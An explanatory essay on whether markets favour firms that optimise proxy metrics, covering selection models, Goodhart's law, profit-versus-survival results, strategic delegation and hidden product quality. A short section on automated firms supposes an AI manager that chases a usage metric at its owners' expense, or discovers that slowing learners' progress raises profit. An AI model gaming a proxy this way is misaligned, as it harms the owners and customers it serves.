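# Whether markets favour firms that optimise proxy metrics, and how automation could change the make-up of the economy

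## What is market selection, and what is a proxy?

Market selection is the process by which some firms and business practices gain share while others shrink, fail or attract fewer imitators. Economists borrowed the idea from evolutionary biology, and it helps explain how an industry can change over thirty years even when few of its firms change much. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure, as exam marks stand in for learning and clicks for a reader's satisfaction. Proxies affect market selection because buyers, investors and managers can act only on what they observe. A firm that is good at raising a proxy may therefore outgrow a rival that is good at what the proxy stands for. How often that happens, whether the advantage lasts, and whether it would become more common if AI systems ran firms are open to dispute.

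### How selection among firms works

Fontanelli (2023), in *Theories of market selection*, uses "selection" to mean any market mechanism that determines firms' size, growth and survival through competition. The most visible channel is exit. When a firm goes bankrupt, the average characteristics of firms in the market change, even though the survivors have done nothing differently. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, point out that each round of exit removes some variety, so the process eventually stops unless something replenishes it.

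The second channel is growth, in which one firm expands faster than the others and makes up more of the industry, without any firm having to fail. The third is imitation, in which rivals, new entrants and a firm's own branches copy its routines, meaning its settled ways of doing a job. For example, a restaurant chain may open new outlets from a template at headquarters. Copies are rarely exact, so imitation produces new variety and can continue indefinitely. It also allows a practice to outlive the firm that invented it.

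Market selection depends on three conditions. Firms must differ (variation), their practices must persist and pass to successors, branches or imitators (inheritance), and the differences must affect which firms do well (unequal success). *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism*, an essay on evolutionary explanation in the social sciences, treats variation, selection and inheritance as the core principles for any evolving population, and holds that they can be used even where people act intentionally. Without any one of the three conditions, the process stops. If a firm redrew its pricing policy at random every month, a policy that succeeded one month would not last into the next. If fires closed restaurants regardless of how well they cooked, there would be fewer restaurants and the food would be about as good as before. Hodgson and Knudsen make the same point with reindeer: a wolverine that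 catches the slowest animals raises the average speed of the herd, while an avalanche kills at random.

These conditions do not guarantee improvement. Selection would still occur, as they note, if a dictator eliminated the most efficient firms. In this literature, "fitness" means only the capacity to grow under whatever conditions prevail.

### The replicator rule

Economists often describe the growth channel with an equation from population biology, which Metcalfe (1994), in *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process*, was among the first to apply to competing firms. Let s be a firm's share of the market, g its growth rate, and ḡ the average growth rate of all firms, weighted by their shares. The firm's size grows by a factor of 1 + g while the whole market grows by 1 + ḡ, so its new share is

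s′ = s × (1 + g) / (1 + ḡ)

and the change in its share is

s′ − s = s × (g − ḡ) / (1 + ḡ).

A firm's market share rises when it grows faster than the average and falls when it grows more slowly, in proportion to the gap. *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics* (Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe, 2016) gives the same rule in another form, where a firm's new share is its old share times its relative fitness.

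Suppose two subscription apps start with equal numbers of subscribers, and one grows at 10% a year and the other at 6%. Average growth in the first year is 8%, and the faster app's share rises from 50% to 50.9%. After ten years the split is about 59 to 41, and after twenty about 68 to 32. The ratio of the faster app's subscribers to the slower app's rises by a little under 4% a year, so the faster app would need almost sixty years to reach a 90% share. Meanwhile, the slower app has more than three times as many subscribers after twenty years as it began with, so its managers may see no reason to change.

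The example assumes a fixed growth gap, but in real competition the gap changes. Fontanelli gives a more general version, where growth depends on some measure of fitness, such as productivity or quality, multiplied by a parameter for the strength of selection. That parameter is low where customers find it hard to search or switch, or know little about what is on sale. If differences in fitness stayed fixed, the market would end in monopoly. Before that happens, existing firms learn and new ones enter, which keeps changing how firms rank.

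### Selection and intention

Suppose the faster-growing app sends its subscribers six notifications a day and the slower-growing one sends two. The average subscriber receives four a day at the start, 4.4 after ten years and 4.7 after twenty. The average rises even though neither company has changed how many notifications it sends, and no manager set out to make the industry more intrusive.

A formula due to the population geneticist George Price separates this kind of change from the deliberate kind. For a characteristic z and relative fitness w, Holm and colleagues give it as

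change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

The covariance is the selection effect, the change that comes from firms with more of the characteristic growing faster or slower than the rest. The other term is the average change inside firms. In the example, the covariance accounts for all of the change in the average. If both companies had instead read a report in favour of notifications and each added 0.7 a day, with their shares unchanged, the average would have moved just as far, but entirely through the second term. The two cases look the same in the industry average, but the difference matters for remedies because persuading managers to behave better acts on the second term and may do little about the first.

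*Unconscious Economics*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, divides the effects of incentives in a similar way. If a website pays video makers by the view, some will deliberately write misleading titles, and others will drift towards them by repeating whatever worked last time. Even if nobody changes their habits, the people whose natural style leans towards such titles will gain more viewers and influence. The essay suggests that drift and selection probably matter more than deliberate choice, but it supports this with examples, not measurements. The claim that selection *can* work without intention is better established and much older. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined travellers choosing roads at random when only one road has petrol stations, so that only those who happen to take it can keep going. Milton Friedman used similar reasoning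 to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit.

A practice can also spread without helping the firm that has it. The faster app may be growing because its lessons are better, and its notifications would then spread with it even if they contributed nothing. Holm and colleagues call selection confounded when correlated characteristics interact in this way, and warn that studying one characteristic alone can mislead. So the spread of a practice is weak evidence that it helps the firms that adopt it.

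### From metric to profit, and from profit to benefit

A goal is what someone wants an activity to achieve. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) assigns each possible state of the world a true value G to the person making the decision. That person cannot observe G, so they act on a measure M instead, for instance by accepting only states where M exceeds some threshold. Proxy failure is the weakening of the link between M and G once somebody rewards M or selection favours it. It is usually called Goodhart's law, after a remark Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy. Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025).

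Proxies are still useful, and a sizeable company could hardly operate without them. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) starts from the premise that metrics help to measure systems and motivate people, and attributes the problems to using them naively.

Discussions of Goodhart's law in business often conflate two proxy relationships. Take an app that teaches Spanish for a flat monthly fee. Its managers track minutes of use, its owners want profit, and its subscribers want to speak Spanish. Minutes are a proxy for profit, and profit is a proxy for benefit to subscribers and, more loosely, to everyone else the business affects. Profit is therefore the goal when we ask whether minutes are a good metric, but a proxy when we ask whether the company does any good.

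Minutes can stop predicting profit even when nobody learns any less Spanish. Users pay a flat fee, so extra minutes bring in no money directly. The managers count them because heavy users tend to renew. Suppose the product team adds a licensed puzzle game, and minutes double. The puzzle players renew no more often than before, and the licence is expensive, so the owners' profit falls even though the metric has risen.

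The other link can break even when the metric works perfectly. Suppose the team notices that subscribers cancel once they can hold a conversation, so the team slows the course down, repeats easy material and adds a daily streak that people hate to lose. Minutes and renewals go up, and profit follows, but subscribers end the year speaking worse Spanish than they would have with the original course.

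Competition affects these two failures differently. A company that wastes money on the wrong metric tends to grow more slowly than a rival with a better one, so selection offers some correction. That correction may be slow. In the two-app example, where growth rates differ by four percentage points, the weaker company still has a third of the market after twenty years. The slowed-down course, by contrast, earns more than an honest one, and selection works against it only if subscribers notice and leave, or if new customers can tell the two apps apart before they sign up. How well a learner will speak after a year is a hidden quality, meaning one that matters to buyers but that they cannot check when they buy. The usual argument that profit tracks benefit depends on buyers being informed and able to go elsewhere, and on there being no large harm to third parties. Where those conditions fail,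 a firm's growth and profit are poor evidence that it is useful.

### How proxies fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, and each can affect either link.

The simplest is noise, which they call regressional. If the measure equals the goal plus random error, then picking the highest score selects for good luck as well as real merit. Suppose the Spanish app tries out a hundred home screens for a week and keeps the one with the most minutes. If luck and real differences contribute equally to the spread of scores, and both follow a bell curve, only half of the winner's measured lead over the average is likely to be real. The winner is still the best choice available, and the harm is mostly that its score overstates how well it will do later. Every inexact measure has this problem, but its severity depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application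 to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do little harm. It also shows that if enormous errors are common enough, meaning that the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores among the very top scorers go with *lower* real value.

A proxy can also fail at extreme values, because a relationship that holds over the usual range may not hold outside it. The original rule may have been too simple, or a different process may take over. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads low in winds above the gauge's design limit. Time on the Spanish app may track learning quite well between ten minutes and an hour a day, but six hours a day may instead reflect compulsive use or a phone left running.

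Causal failure happens when someone intervenes on the measure itself. Keen learners spend longer on the app and renew more often, so minutes predict renewals. Adding autoplay raises minutes without making anyone keener, so minutes stop predicting renewals. In the crudest case, a teacher alters students' marks, which doesn't change how much they have learned but makes the marks useless as a measure of it.

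The last mechanism is gaming, or adversarial failure, in which somebody responds to the measure with different aims from whoever set it. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, which they treat as possibly legendary, about British officials in India whose bounty for dead cobras encouraged people to breed them. In the app company, a team whose bonus depends on minutes might start counting time when the screen is idle. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that the online environment and current business practices make all of these failures worse.

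Proxy failures caused by noise and extreme values require only selection pressure, and Manheim and Garrabrant count evolutionary selection as one form of it. If customers pick the app with the most impressive usage figures, those figures can therefore stop reflecting how much users learn, even if nobody decides to pursue them. Gaming may not require intent either, since companies that happen to count idle time will report better numbers and draw more investment than companies that don't.

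### Automated firms

An automated firm is one in which AI systems make the management decisions and do most of the work. Its owners and customers may still be people. A company whose engineers write code with AI assistants does not qualify if human managers still make the decisions. The Spanish app would qualify if AI systems chose its metrics, rewrote its course, set its price and bought its advertising.

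Exit, growth and imitation apply to such a firm as to any other, since none of them depends on what a manager intends. The two links also apply. An AI manager told to raise minutes could ruin the owners by adding puzzle games, and one told to raise profit could discover on its own that subscribers cancel once they are fluent.

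## Do markets select the firms that maximise profit?

Selection puts some pressure on firms that spend their owners' money on the wrong metric. Since the 1950s, economists have relied on versions of a stronger argument, that competition eventually removes every firm that fails to maximise profit. Profit here means the owners' profit, regardless of how it affects buyers. The argument holds in some markets, but it can fail when earnings are risky, when prices respond to what firms produce, or when a firm has only a few competitors.

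### The as-if argument

Alchian questioned what "maximising profit" means when nobody knows the future. Each choice a manager makes then has a range of possible outcomes. One project may have a higher average return but a real chance of ruin, while another has a lower average return and little risk, and the goal of maximising profit does not determine which to choose. Alchian therefore set aside how managers reason and argued that the firms that survive are those that actually made a profit, whether through skill or luck.

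Economists can make predictions on this basis. Suppose wages rise, and every employer truthfully tells an interviewer that he won't change the size of his workforce. Firms that already use fewer workers per machine now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive, and the industry still ends up with fewer workers per machine.

Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that firms behave *as if* they knew their costs and demand and chose whatever gave the highest expected return. He compared them to an expert billiard player, who does not solve equations before each shot. We can still predict his shots well by supposing that he does, because someone who played very differently would not be an expert. Similarly, Friedman argued, businesses that come close to maximising returns prosper and expand, while the others lose resources and need outside money to keep going. He gave more weight, however,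 to the many occasions on which economists had used the hypothesis without, in his view, seeing its predictions fail.

In Alchian's account, the firms that survive need only be better than their actual rivals. He compared the market to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if nobody tries hard. He also didn't think a firm's long survival proves much. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the scores are level again. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand. A hundred-year-old company may therefore owe its age to luck, and we can't tell without knowing how many companies started when it did.

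Stephen Enke tried to reconcile the two positions in 1951. He argued that where firms compete actively, only those very near the optimum can earn enough to stay in business. But that requires some firm to be near the optimum. Blume and Easley point out in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) that selection can work only on the kinds of behaviour already present in the economy.

Edith Penrose, an economist who studied how firms grow, published the first criticism of Alchian's argument, according to Gojon (2023). She thought the biological analogy was poor because firms innovate when people are trying to achieve something, and treating innovation as a chance mutation leaves it unexplained. She also questioned whether economists could know which firms would survive. If they could work out the conditions for survival, she saw no clear reason why businesspeople could not do the same.

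Her objection limits Alchian's argument without refuting it, because selection can work alongside deliberate choice. Alchian himself allowed for deliberate imitation and trial and error, though he doubted that trial and error would lead a firm to the best policy. He wrote that a near-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks can climb to the top of its rock, but may have to go down again to reach the top of the heap.

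### Where the argument holds

Sidney Winter, and later Winter and Richard Nelson, turned the argument into explicit models. In the version that Blume and Easley describe, prices are fixed, every firm has access to the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. Under those conditions, the earnings of profit-maximising firms grow fastest, and those firms come to dominate the market.

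Imagine a hundred bakeries with the same ovens and recipes. Those that bake the most profitable quantity earn 10% a year on their capital, and the rest earn 8%. If they all reinvest everything, the better group's share rises every year, as the faster-growing app's did. Each of the conditions matters. If the price of bread fell as the better bakeries expanded, the most profitable quantity might change. If one bakery owned a patented oven, it could earn more than the others even if it were badly run. And if its owners spent their profits instead of reinvesting them, the most profitable bakery might not grow at all.

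Nelson and Winter knew that the ranking of firms by profit could change with market conditions. Tjalling Koopmans had raised a more basic objection in 1957, arguing that if selection is the reason to believe that firms maximise profit, economists should model the selection process instead of assuming its result.

The as-if argument can survive that exercise. *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo, 2009) models an industry in which no firm tries to maximise anything. One firm enters in each period, whatever its prospects. It picks an output at random, never changes it, and leaves when its accumulated losses exceed its accumulated profits. Luo proves that if each firm is tiny relative to the market and entry costs are low enough, then after a long time the survivors will almost certainly produce close to their profit-maximising outputs. New firms keep pushing prices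 down until only firms with the best technology, the most favourable demand and the right output can break even, so a firm that happens to pick its best output will still fail if its costs are too high.

This strongly supports Friedman, but the market it describes is unusual. Varied new firms keep entering, demand and technology do not change, and no firm is large enough to do much harm to any particular rival.

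### Average returns and survival

Suppose a firm can invest its capital in a venture that, in each period, is equally likely to double the money or cut it to 40% of its previous value. The average gain is 20% per period, so a manager would maximise the firm's expected final capital by investing everything every time.

Almost every firm that does so will dwindle. One good period and one bad one multiply its capital by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, a loss of 20%. After 50 good periods and 50 bad ones, it has about one seventy-thousandth of its starting capital. Only about one firm in ten would have more capital after a hundred periods than it started with. The average over all possible histories is still about 80 million times the starting capital, because of extremely rare runs of luck.

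A firm that stakes a third of its capital each time, and holds the rest in cash, does much better. Its capital rises by a third in a good period and falls by a fifth in a bad one, so each pair of periods multiplies it by about 1.067. After fifty pairs it has grown about twenty-five-fold. One third is the stake that gives the highest long-run growth rate. Gamblers call the general formula the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. The more cautious firm has a lower expected return in every period but will almost certainly end up larger.

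Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, found a related conflict between profit and survival. In their model, a firm pays dividends and holds a reserve of capital. Its random earnings, positive on average, add to the reserve or drain it, and the firm fails if the reserve reaches zero. If the manager maximises profit, defined as the expected total of all future dividends discounted at the market rate of interest, the firm is certain to fail eventually.

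The proof compares the value to the owners of keeping an extra pound in the reserve with the value of paying it out today. When the reserve is nearly empty, that pound may save the firm and all its future dividends, so keeping it is worth more than a pound to the owners. As the reserve grows, failure becomes less likely and each additional pound adds less protection. At some level, which Dutta and Radner call b*, an extra pound in the reserve is worth exactly one pound. Beyond b* the owners do better to take the money, so the profit-maximising policy is to pay out nothing while the reserve is below b* and to pay out any excess above it.

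The reserve can therefore never grow past b*. Each time it reaches b*, there is a nonzero chance that a run of losses will empty it before it recovers. If that chance were 1% each time, the firm would have about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred rounds and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving a thousand. With no limit on the number of rounds, the chance of surviving them all is zero. Dutta and Radner also show that the *expected* time to failure is finite.

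A less greedy policy can avoid this. If a firm pays a steady dividend that is smaller than its average earnings, its reserve tends to rise without limit, and each year that it survives makes failure less likely. With average earnings m, variance s, dividend w and starting reserve y, its chance of never failing is

1 − exp[−2(m − w)y / s].

For a firm with average earnings of £1 million a year, a standard deviation of £2 million, and an interest rate of 5%, Dutta and Radner's formulas put b* at about £8.4 million. A profit-maximising firm that starts with this reserve has an expected time to failure of about 120 years. A firm that starts with the same reserve but pays out a steady £800,000 a year has a 57% chance of never failing, but its dividends have a present value of about £13.4 million, compared with £20 million for the profit maximiser.

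These figures also show that the theorem's result can take a long time to appear. Over the first fifty years, each firm has roughly a one-in-three chance of failing. The steady payer gains its advantage later, once it has built up a large reserve, but few industries keep the same technology and risks for centuries.

Investors might refuse to finance a firm that does not maximise profit, and Friedman's argument depends on their doing so. Dutta and Radner reply that the best firms can attract funding without maximising profit. Suppose three projects could return at most £1.60, £1.40 and £1.20 per pound invested, in present value, and investors have enough money to fund all of them. The market return then settles at about £1.20. The manager of the best project only has to offer investors that much, so she can forgo some of her own share to build a larger reserve. Only the weakest of the three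 has to maximise profit to get funded. When new batches of firms keep arriving, those with a chance of lasting for ever accumulate, while the number of profit maximisers levels off because they fail as fast as they arrive. Eventually, almost none of the surviving firms maximise profit.

The conclusion would reverse if anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. No investor would then accept less than the maximum return. With any delay in copying, however short, investors would again accept less. The model's omission of takeovers is more serious, because a raider could buy a firm with an excessive reserve and pay the money out. Dutta and Radner accept that takeovers might limit how much a cautious manager can hoard, depending on what they cost.

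Whether markets select profit maximisers also depends on whether we count firms or wealth. Dutta and Radner mention an earlier model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which cautious firms come to make up nearly all of the population, while the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth.

### Profitable survivors in an inefficient economy

The as-if argument is stronger when there is no risk. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) study an economy with no chance events and no capital market, where each owner has one firm and can expand it only out of retained earnings. They prove that if two owners are equally patient and one's firm consistently earns a lower rate of return, that firm will shrink towards zero relative to the other, even if the two are in different industries.

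Patience matters because it determines how much owners reinvest. Suppose one firm returns £1.12 for each pound put in and its owner reinvests 90% of the revenue, while another returns £1.08 and its owner reinvests 95%. The less profitable firm grows faster, by 2.6% a period compared with 0.8%. A firm that is the only maker of something people need is also an exception. It cannot disappear, however badly its managers run it, because the price of its product would soar as its output shrank.

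So profit maximisers often win in this economy. But Blume and Easley show that the economy may still fail to produce as much as it can in the proportions that buyers want, because growth changes prices. Friedman's readers usually want to conclude that it will succeed.

The simplest example has two firms and two goods that buyers want together, such as printers and ink. Each firm makes mainly one of the goods. If the printer firm has grown too large, it makes too many printers, their price collapses and it takes a heavy loss. It then has less to invest and the ink firm has more, so there is too much ink in the next period. These swings die away if buyers switch readily between goods when relative prices change, but persist if the elasticity of substitution, which measures that readiness, is below about 0.4. In that case, the economy never settles on the right mix, even though both firms maximise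 profit given the money they have.

With more firms the result can be worse. In another example, four firms turn one unit of the same input into different amounts of two goods:

| Firm | Good X | Good Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

An economy that uses only firms 1 and 2 can make more of both goods than one that uses firms 3 and 4. For instance, if firms 1 and 2 divide the input so that they match firm 4's output of X, they make 0.76 of Y, compared with firm 4's 0.70. Yet when buyers are very reluctant to substitute one good for the other (an elasticity below about 0.12), firms 1 and 2 disappear and the inefficient firms 3 and 4 take over. The prices of the two goods swing widely, and firms 1 and 2 are more specialised, so their large losses probably undo their large gains, as happens to the firm that stakes everything. In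 simulations of a similar market, a newcomer with firm 1's technology lost its money to the two inefficient firms even when it started with a third of all the capital.

An elasticity of 0.12 is extreme, and Blume and Easley chose the numbers to make a point. They also note that firms 1 and 2 could simply merge and divide their capital sensibly, after which firms 3 and 4 would disappear. But the example still refutes the general claim that competition must remove inefficient firms. Higher productivity helps a firm survive only if the firm earns more at the prices it faces.

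A capital market ought to help, because investors would not put money into printers just before a glut. Blume and Easley prove that if all investors forecast correctly, the economy is efficient from the start. Firms that fail to maximise profit never receive funding, so there are none for the market to remove. If some investors are wrong, a badly run firm can survive for as long as its backers do, so its removal depends on whether the market removes mistaken investors.

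Markets do not necessarily select the firms that maximise profit. In one example, a mistaken investor always puts 87.5% of his money into a good technology and the rest into an inferior one. His rival wrongly forecasts the prices that would prevail if everybody were rational. The rival invests too little in the good technology, so its product is scarce and the mistaken investor gains from his large investment in it. The rival, though better informed, takes over the market only if he starts with more than about 99.94% of the wealth. An investor who correctly predicted everyone else's mistakes would do better, and in the cases that Blume and Easley work through, he earns at least as much as anyone else. They think it unreasonable to assume that markets contain such investors.

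Later work gives the argument more support where markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event. Blume and Easley report that, among equally patient investors in such markets, those with accurate beliefs win in the long run. They may not win in incomplete markets because, if optimists bid up asset prices, an investor with accurate beliefs may choose to save less and so end up with a shrinking share of the wealth.

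### Gaining by aiming at something other than profit

The firms discussed so far take their rivals' behaviour as given. In an industry with two or three large firms, each has to consider how the others will respond, and a firm can then earn more profit by pursuing a goal other than profit.

In a simple example, two firms make the same product at the same cost. Each chooses how much to produce, and the margin (price less cost) on each unit is 12 minus their total output. If one firm makes 4, the other earns 15 by making 3, 16 by making 4 and 15 by making 5. So 4 is its best choice, and the same is true for its rival. Two profit maximisers therefore make 4 each, at a margin of 4, and earn 16 each.

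Now suppose the owner of one firm pays her manager a small percentage of a score, which is profit plus 3 for every unit sold. The manager behaves as though each unit cost 3 less to make. The rival learns of the contract before production begins, expects this manager to produce more, and cuts its own output. The owner's firm makes 6 units and the rival makes 3, the margin falls to 3, and they earn 18 and 9. The owner's profit is higher than it would be if her manager maximised profit.

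She could not have achieved this just by announcing a plan to make 6 units. Once the rival had cut its output to 3, an ordinary profit maximiser would want to cut its own output to 4.5 units and earn 20.25. The rival would foresee that and refuse to cut back so far. The sales bonus makes the threat believable because it makes the manager want to sell 6. John Vickers (1985) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) developed this explanation of why owners might reward sales as well as profit.

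The advantage shrinks if both owners pay a bonus. When each chooses the best bonus given the other's, both settle on 2.4 per unit. Each firm then makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52, compared with the 16 each would earn without bonuses. But neither owner gains by dropping the bonus alone, because that owner's firm would then earn only 10.24.

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, described another way for a firm to gain by not maximising profit, which works even if its rival doesn't back down. He called it spiteful behaviour. Suppose two firms each produce 4 units and earn a profit of 16 before fixed costs. If one raises its output to 5 and the other stays at 4, the margin falls to 3 per unit, so the first firm's profit falls to 15 and the other's to 12. If each had fixed costs of 14, only the first firm could cover them. Schaffer concluded that such a firm may be less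 likely to survive than if it had maximised profit, but still more likely to survive than its competitors.

In this game, a firm that wants its profit to exceed its rival's by as much as possible makes 6 units, whatever the rival does. If both firms want this, they make 12 units in total and the margin is zero, so neither earns a profit.

Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1997 that firms can reach the same outcome without spite, by copying whoever is most profitable. Both firms receive the same margin on each unit, so while that margin is positive, the larger firm earns more, the smaller one copies it, and output rises. If total output exceeds 12, each unit makes a loss, so the larger firm loses more and copies the smaller one. If firms occasionally experiment, both produce 6 units nearly all the time, because a firm that departs from 6 earns less than its rival. For example, a firm that moves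 from 6 to 5 earns 5, while its rival earns 6.

Buyers benefit from this. Their gain is the difference between what they would be willing to pay and what they actually pay, which in this example is half the square of total output.

| What the firms pursue | Outputs | Margin | Profits | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pursue profit | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 | 32 |
| One has a sales bonus | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 | 40.5 |
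| Both have sales bonuses | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 | 46.1 |
| Both pursue a lead in profit | 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 72 |

In the bottom row, competition has moved both firms as far as possible from their owners' goal, and buyers are better off than in any other row. Buyers keep this advantage only while both firms stay in business. If one goes bankrupt and nobody replaces it, the survivor can cut its output to 6, charge a margin of 6 and earn 36. Buyers' gain then falls to 18, little more than half what it was when both firms maximised profit.

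### When firms compete on price

A sales bonus raises the owner's profit because the rival responds to a larger output by cutting its own. When firms compete on price, a rival can often safely raise its price after the other firm does, so an owner may gain from a manager who is *less* keen to sell.

Suppose two firms make slightly different products and sell 8 units between them. At equal prices they sell 4 each, and a firm loses one unit to its rival for every pound by which its price is higher. Profit maximisers charge a margin of £4 and earn £16 each. If one owner deducts 3 from her manager's score for each unit sold, he will charge a margin of £6, and the rival will respond by charging £5. The first firm then sells 3 units and earns £18, while its rival sells 5 and earns £25. If both owners choose the best penalty, the margin doubles to £8 and each firm earns £32. Buyers pay for the owners'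 whole gain, because they always purchase the same amount. Fershtman and Judd found the same reversal in their own analysis of price competition.

However, a penalty on sales is less likely than a bonus to spread through selection. The owner who introduced it earned £2 more than before, but her rival gained £9. If firms grow in line with their profits, hers will lose share, and firms that copy the most successful one will copy her rival. Spite still leads to aggressive competition. A firm that wants the biggest lead over its rival sets a margin of £2 in this market, whatever the rival does, and when both do so they earn £8 each. Whether price competition helps or hurts buyers therefore depends partly on whether firms succeed by earning more than before or more than their rivals.

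### How distorted aims can persist

Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel generalised the argument in *What to Maximize If You Must* (2007). They considered players whose aims differ somewhat from their true payoffs, as the manager's score differs from the owner's profit. In almost every game where players' actions affect one another's payoffs, and for almost every kind of distortion, some amount of distortion raises the player's true payoff because of how the others respond. The helpful direction depends on the game. In the quantity example, the firm gains when its manager overvalues sales, and in the price example, when its manager is reluctant to sell.

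Selection that rewards true payoffs will therefore not lead everyone to maximise them. If everyone did, someone whose goals were slightly distorted in the right direction could earn more than the rest. The owners designed this distortion through their contracts, but a founder who happened to love market share would have the same effect on her rivals.

A distorted aim can change what rivals do only if they can detect it, though Heifetz and his colleagues show that such aims can persist even when others observe them imperfectly. Suppose the owner in the quantity game secretly gives her manager the sales bonus of 3. The rival expects an ordinary profit maximiser and makes 4 units, while the manager makes 5.5. The margin falls to 2.5, and the firm earns 13.75, less than the 16 it would have earned without the bonus. The secret bonus fails as a commitment because it doesn't lead the rival to cut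 output, but the firm still earns more than its rival, which earns 10.

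## When does pursuing a proxy win customers from firms that pursue the goal?

Here the goal is benefit to buyers, and the proxy is whatever buyers use to judge that benefit. Pursuing the proxy tends to win customers when it competes with the goal for the same limited effort and buyers learn how much a product benefits them slowly or never. Buyers have nothing to misjudge when firms differ only in price and output, but most products also have hidden qualities. A firm that neglects these qualities can put the effort it saves into the features that buyers do see.

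### Why effort moves to what someone measures

The same problem arises inside firms, where the goal is the employer's. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers based on pupils' test scores. Supporters thought it would make teachers work harder, but critics thought teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing to drill the basic skills in the test.

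In the simplest version of the model, the worker finds every task equally tiring, so he doesn't mind how he divides his effort. He also enjoys working up to a point, so he will do some work for a fixed wage. Suppose a builder will spend ten hours on a kitchen for a flat fee, and the value of the job is the hours he spends on speed multiplied by the hours he spends on care. The homeowner asks for five of each and gets a job worth 25. If she adds a bonus for finishing early, he may work fourteen hours, but he will spend them all on speed because care earns him no bonus. The job is then worth 14 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in such a case has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

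That result requires the unmeasured task to be indispensable and effort to move freely between tasks. They also derive a more general rule. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, it comes to

best bonus = B₁ − k × B₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and k is the effort that the worker withdraws from the unmeasured task for each extra unit he puts into the measured one. If B₁ and B₂ are both £5 and k is 1, the best bonus is zero. If k is 0.5, it is £2.50. If the tasks help each other, k is negative and the bonus should be more than £5. So rewarding a proxy can be useful when the easiest way to raise it also improves what nobody measures.

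Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, similarly concluded that basing pay on something other than the employer's objective will generally fail to produce the best effort, even when workers don't fear risk. Prendergast (1999), surveying research on incentives in firms, reported that recent empirical work had found workers responding in this way.

An employer can limit the damage by paying a fixed wage, or by giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that managers of company-owned fast-food outlets typically received no explicit bonus on sales or profit, while franchisees running very similar outlets kept at least 90% of sales. Shoppers have neither option, because they pay by the unit and cannot buy a product's looks from one firm and its durability from another.

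### How buyers reward the wrong firm

Suppose two firms make smoke alarms. Each has ten units of effort to divide between ease of use, which buyers can judge in the shop, and a sensor that will still work in eight years, which they can't. The buyer's benefit is the product of the two amounts of effort. One firm divides its effort evenly, for a benefit of 5 × 5 = 25. The other puts eight units into ease of use and two into the sensor, for a benefit of 8 × 2 = 16.

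Buyers know how good the average sensor is but not which firm's is better. If the firms start with equal sales, average effort on sensors is 3.5, so buyers expect a benefit of 5 × 3.5 = 17.5 from the reliable alarm and 8 × 3.5 = 28 from the less reliable one. At the same price, the worse alarm looks much better to them. If each unit of visible effort adds two percentage points to a firm's annual growth, the firms grow at 10% and 16%. After twenty years, the maker of the less reliable alarm has 74% of sales, and the average benefit to buyers has fallen from 20.5 to 18.3.

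Once the less reliable maker has almost the whole market, average effort on sensors is close to 2, and buyers correctly expect a benefit of 16 from its product. But they expect only 10 from the reliable alarm, which would give them 25. A newcomer that put nine units into ease of use would appear to offer 9 × 2 = 18 but would deliver 9. Each such move wins customers and lowers average effort on sensors, until some firm spends all ten units on ease of use and sells an alarm that provides no benefit.

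Buyers can reverse this without perfect information. Suppose reviews move buyers' estimates part of the way from the market average to each firm's true figure. If the two firms start with equal sales, the reliable alarm looks better to buyers once their estimates have moved about 54% of the way.

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, describes a similar decline. Suppose three owners would sell their cars for £2,000, £4,000 and £6,000. A buyer values each car at £500 more than its owner does but can't tell them apart. The average car is worth £4,500 to him, so he offers no more than that, and the owner of the best car keeps it. The remaining two are worth £3,500 to him on average, so the second owner withdraws too, and only the worst car is sold. Good cars leave Akerlof's market, whereas the alarm makers let their products get worse, but in both cases sellers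 can't charge for quality that buyers can't see.

### Why competition may not reveal hidden prices

A firm should find it easier to reveal a price than the life of a sensor, because it can print the price on the box. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson asked when firms would hide the price of an add-on, such as printer ink. If every buyer reasons carefully, firms do not hide prices, because buyers assume that an unstated price is high. But firms may hide the price of ink if some buyers never think about it.

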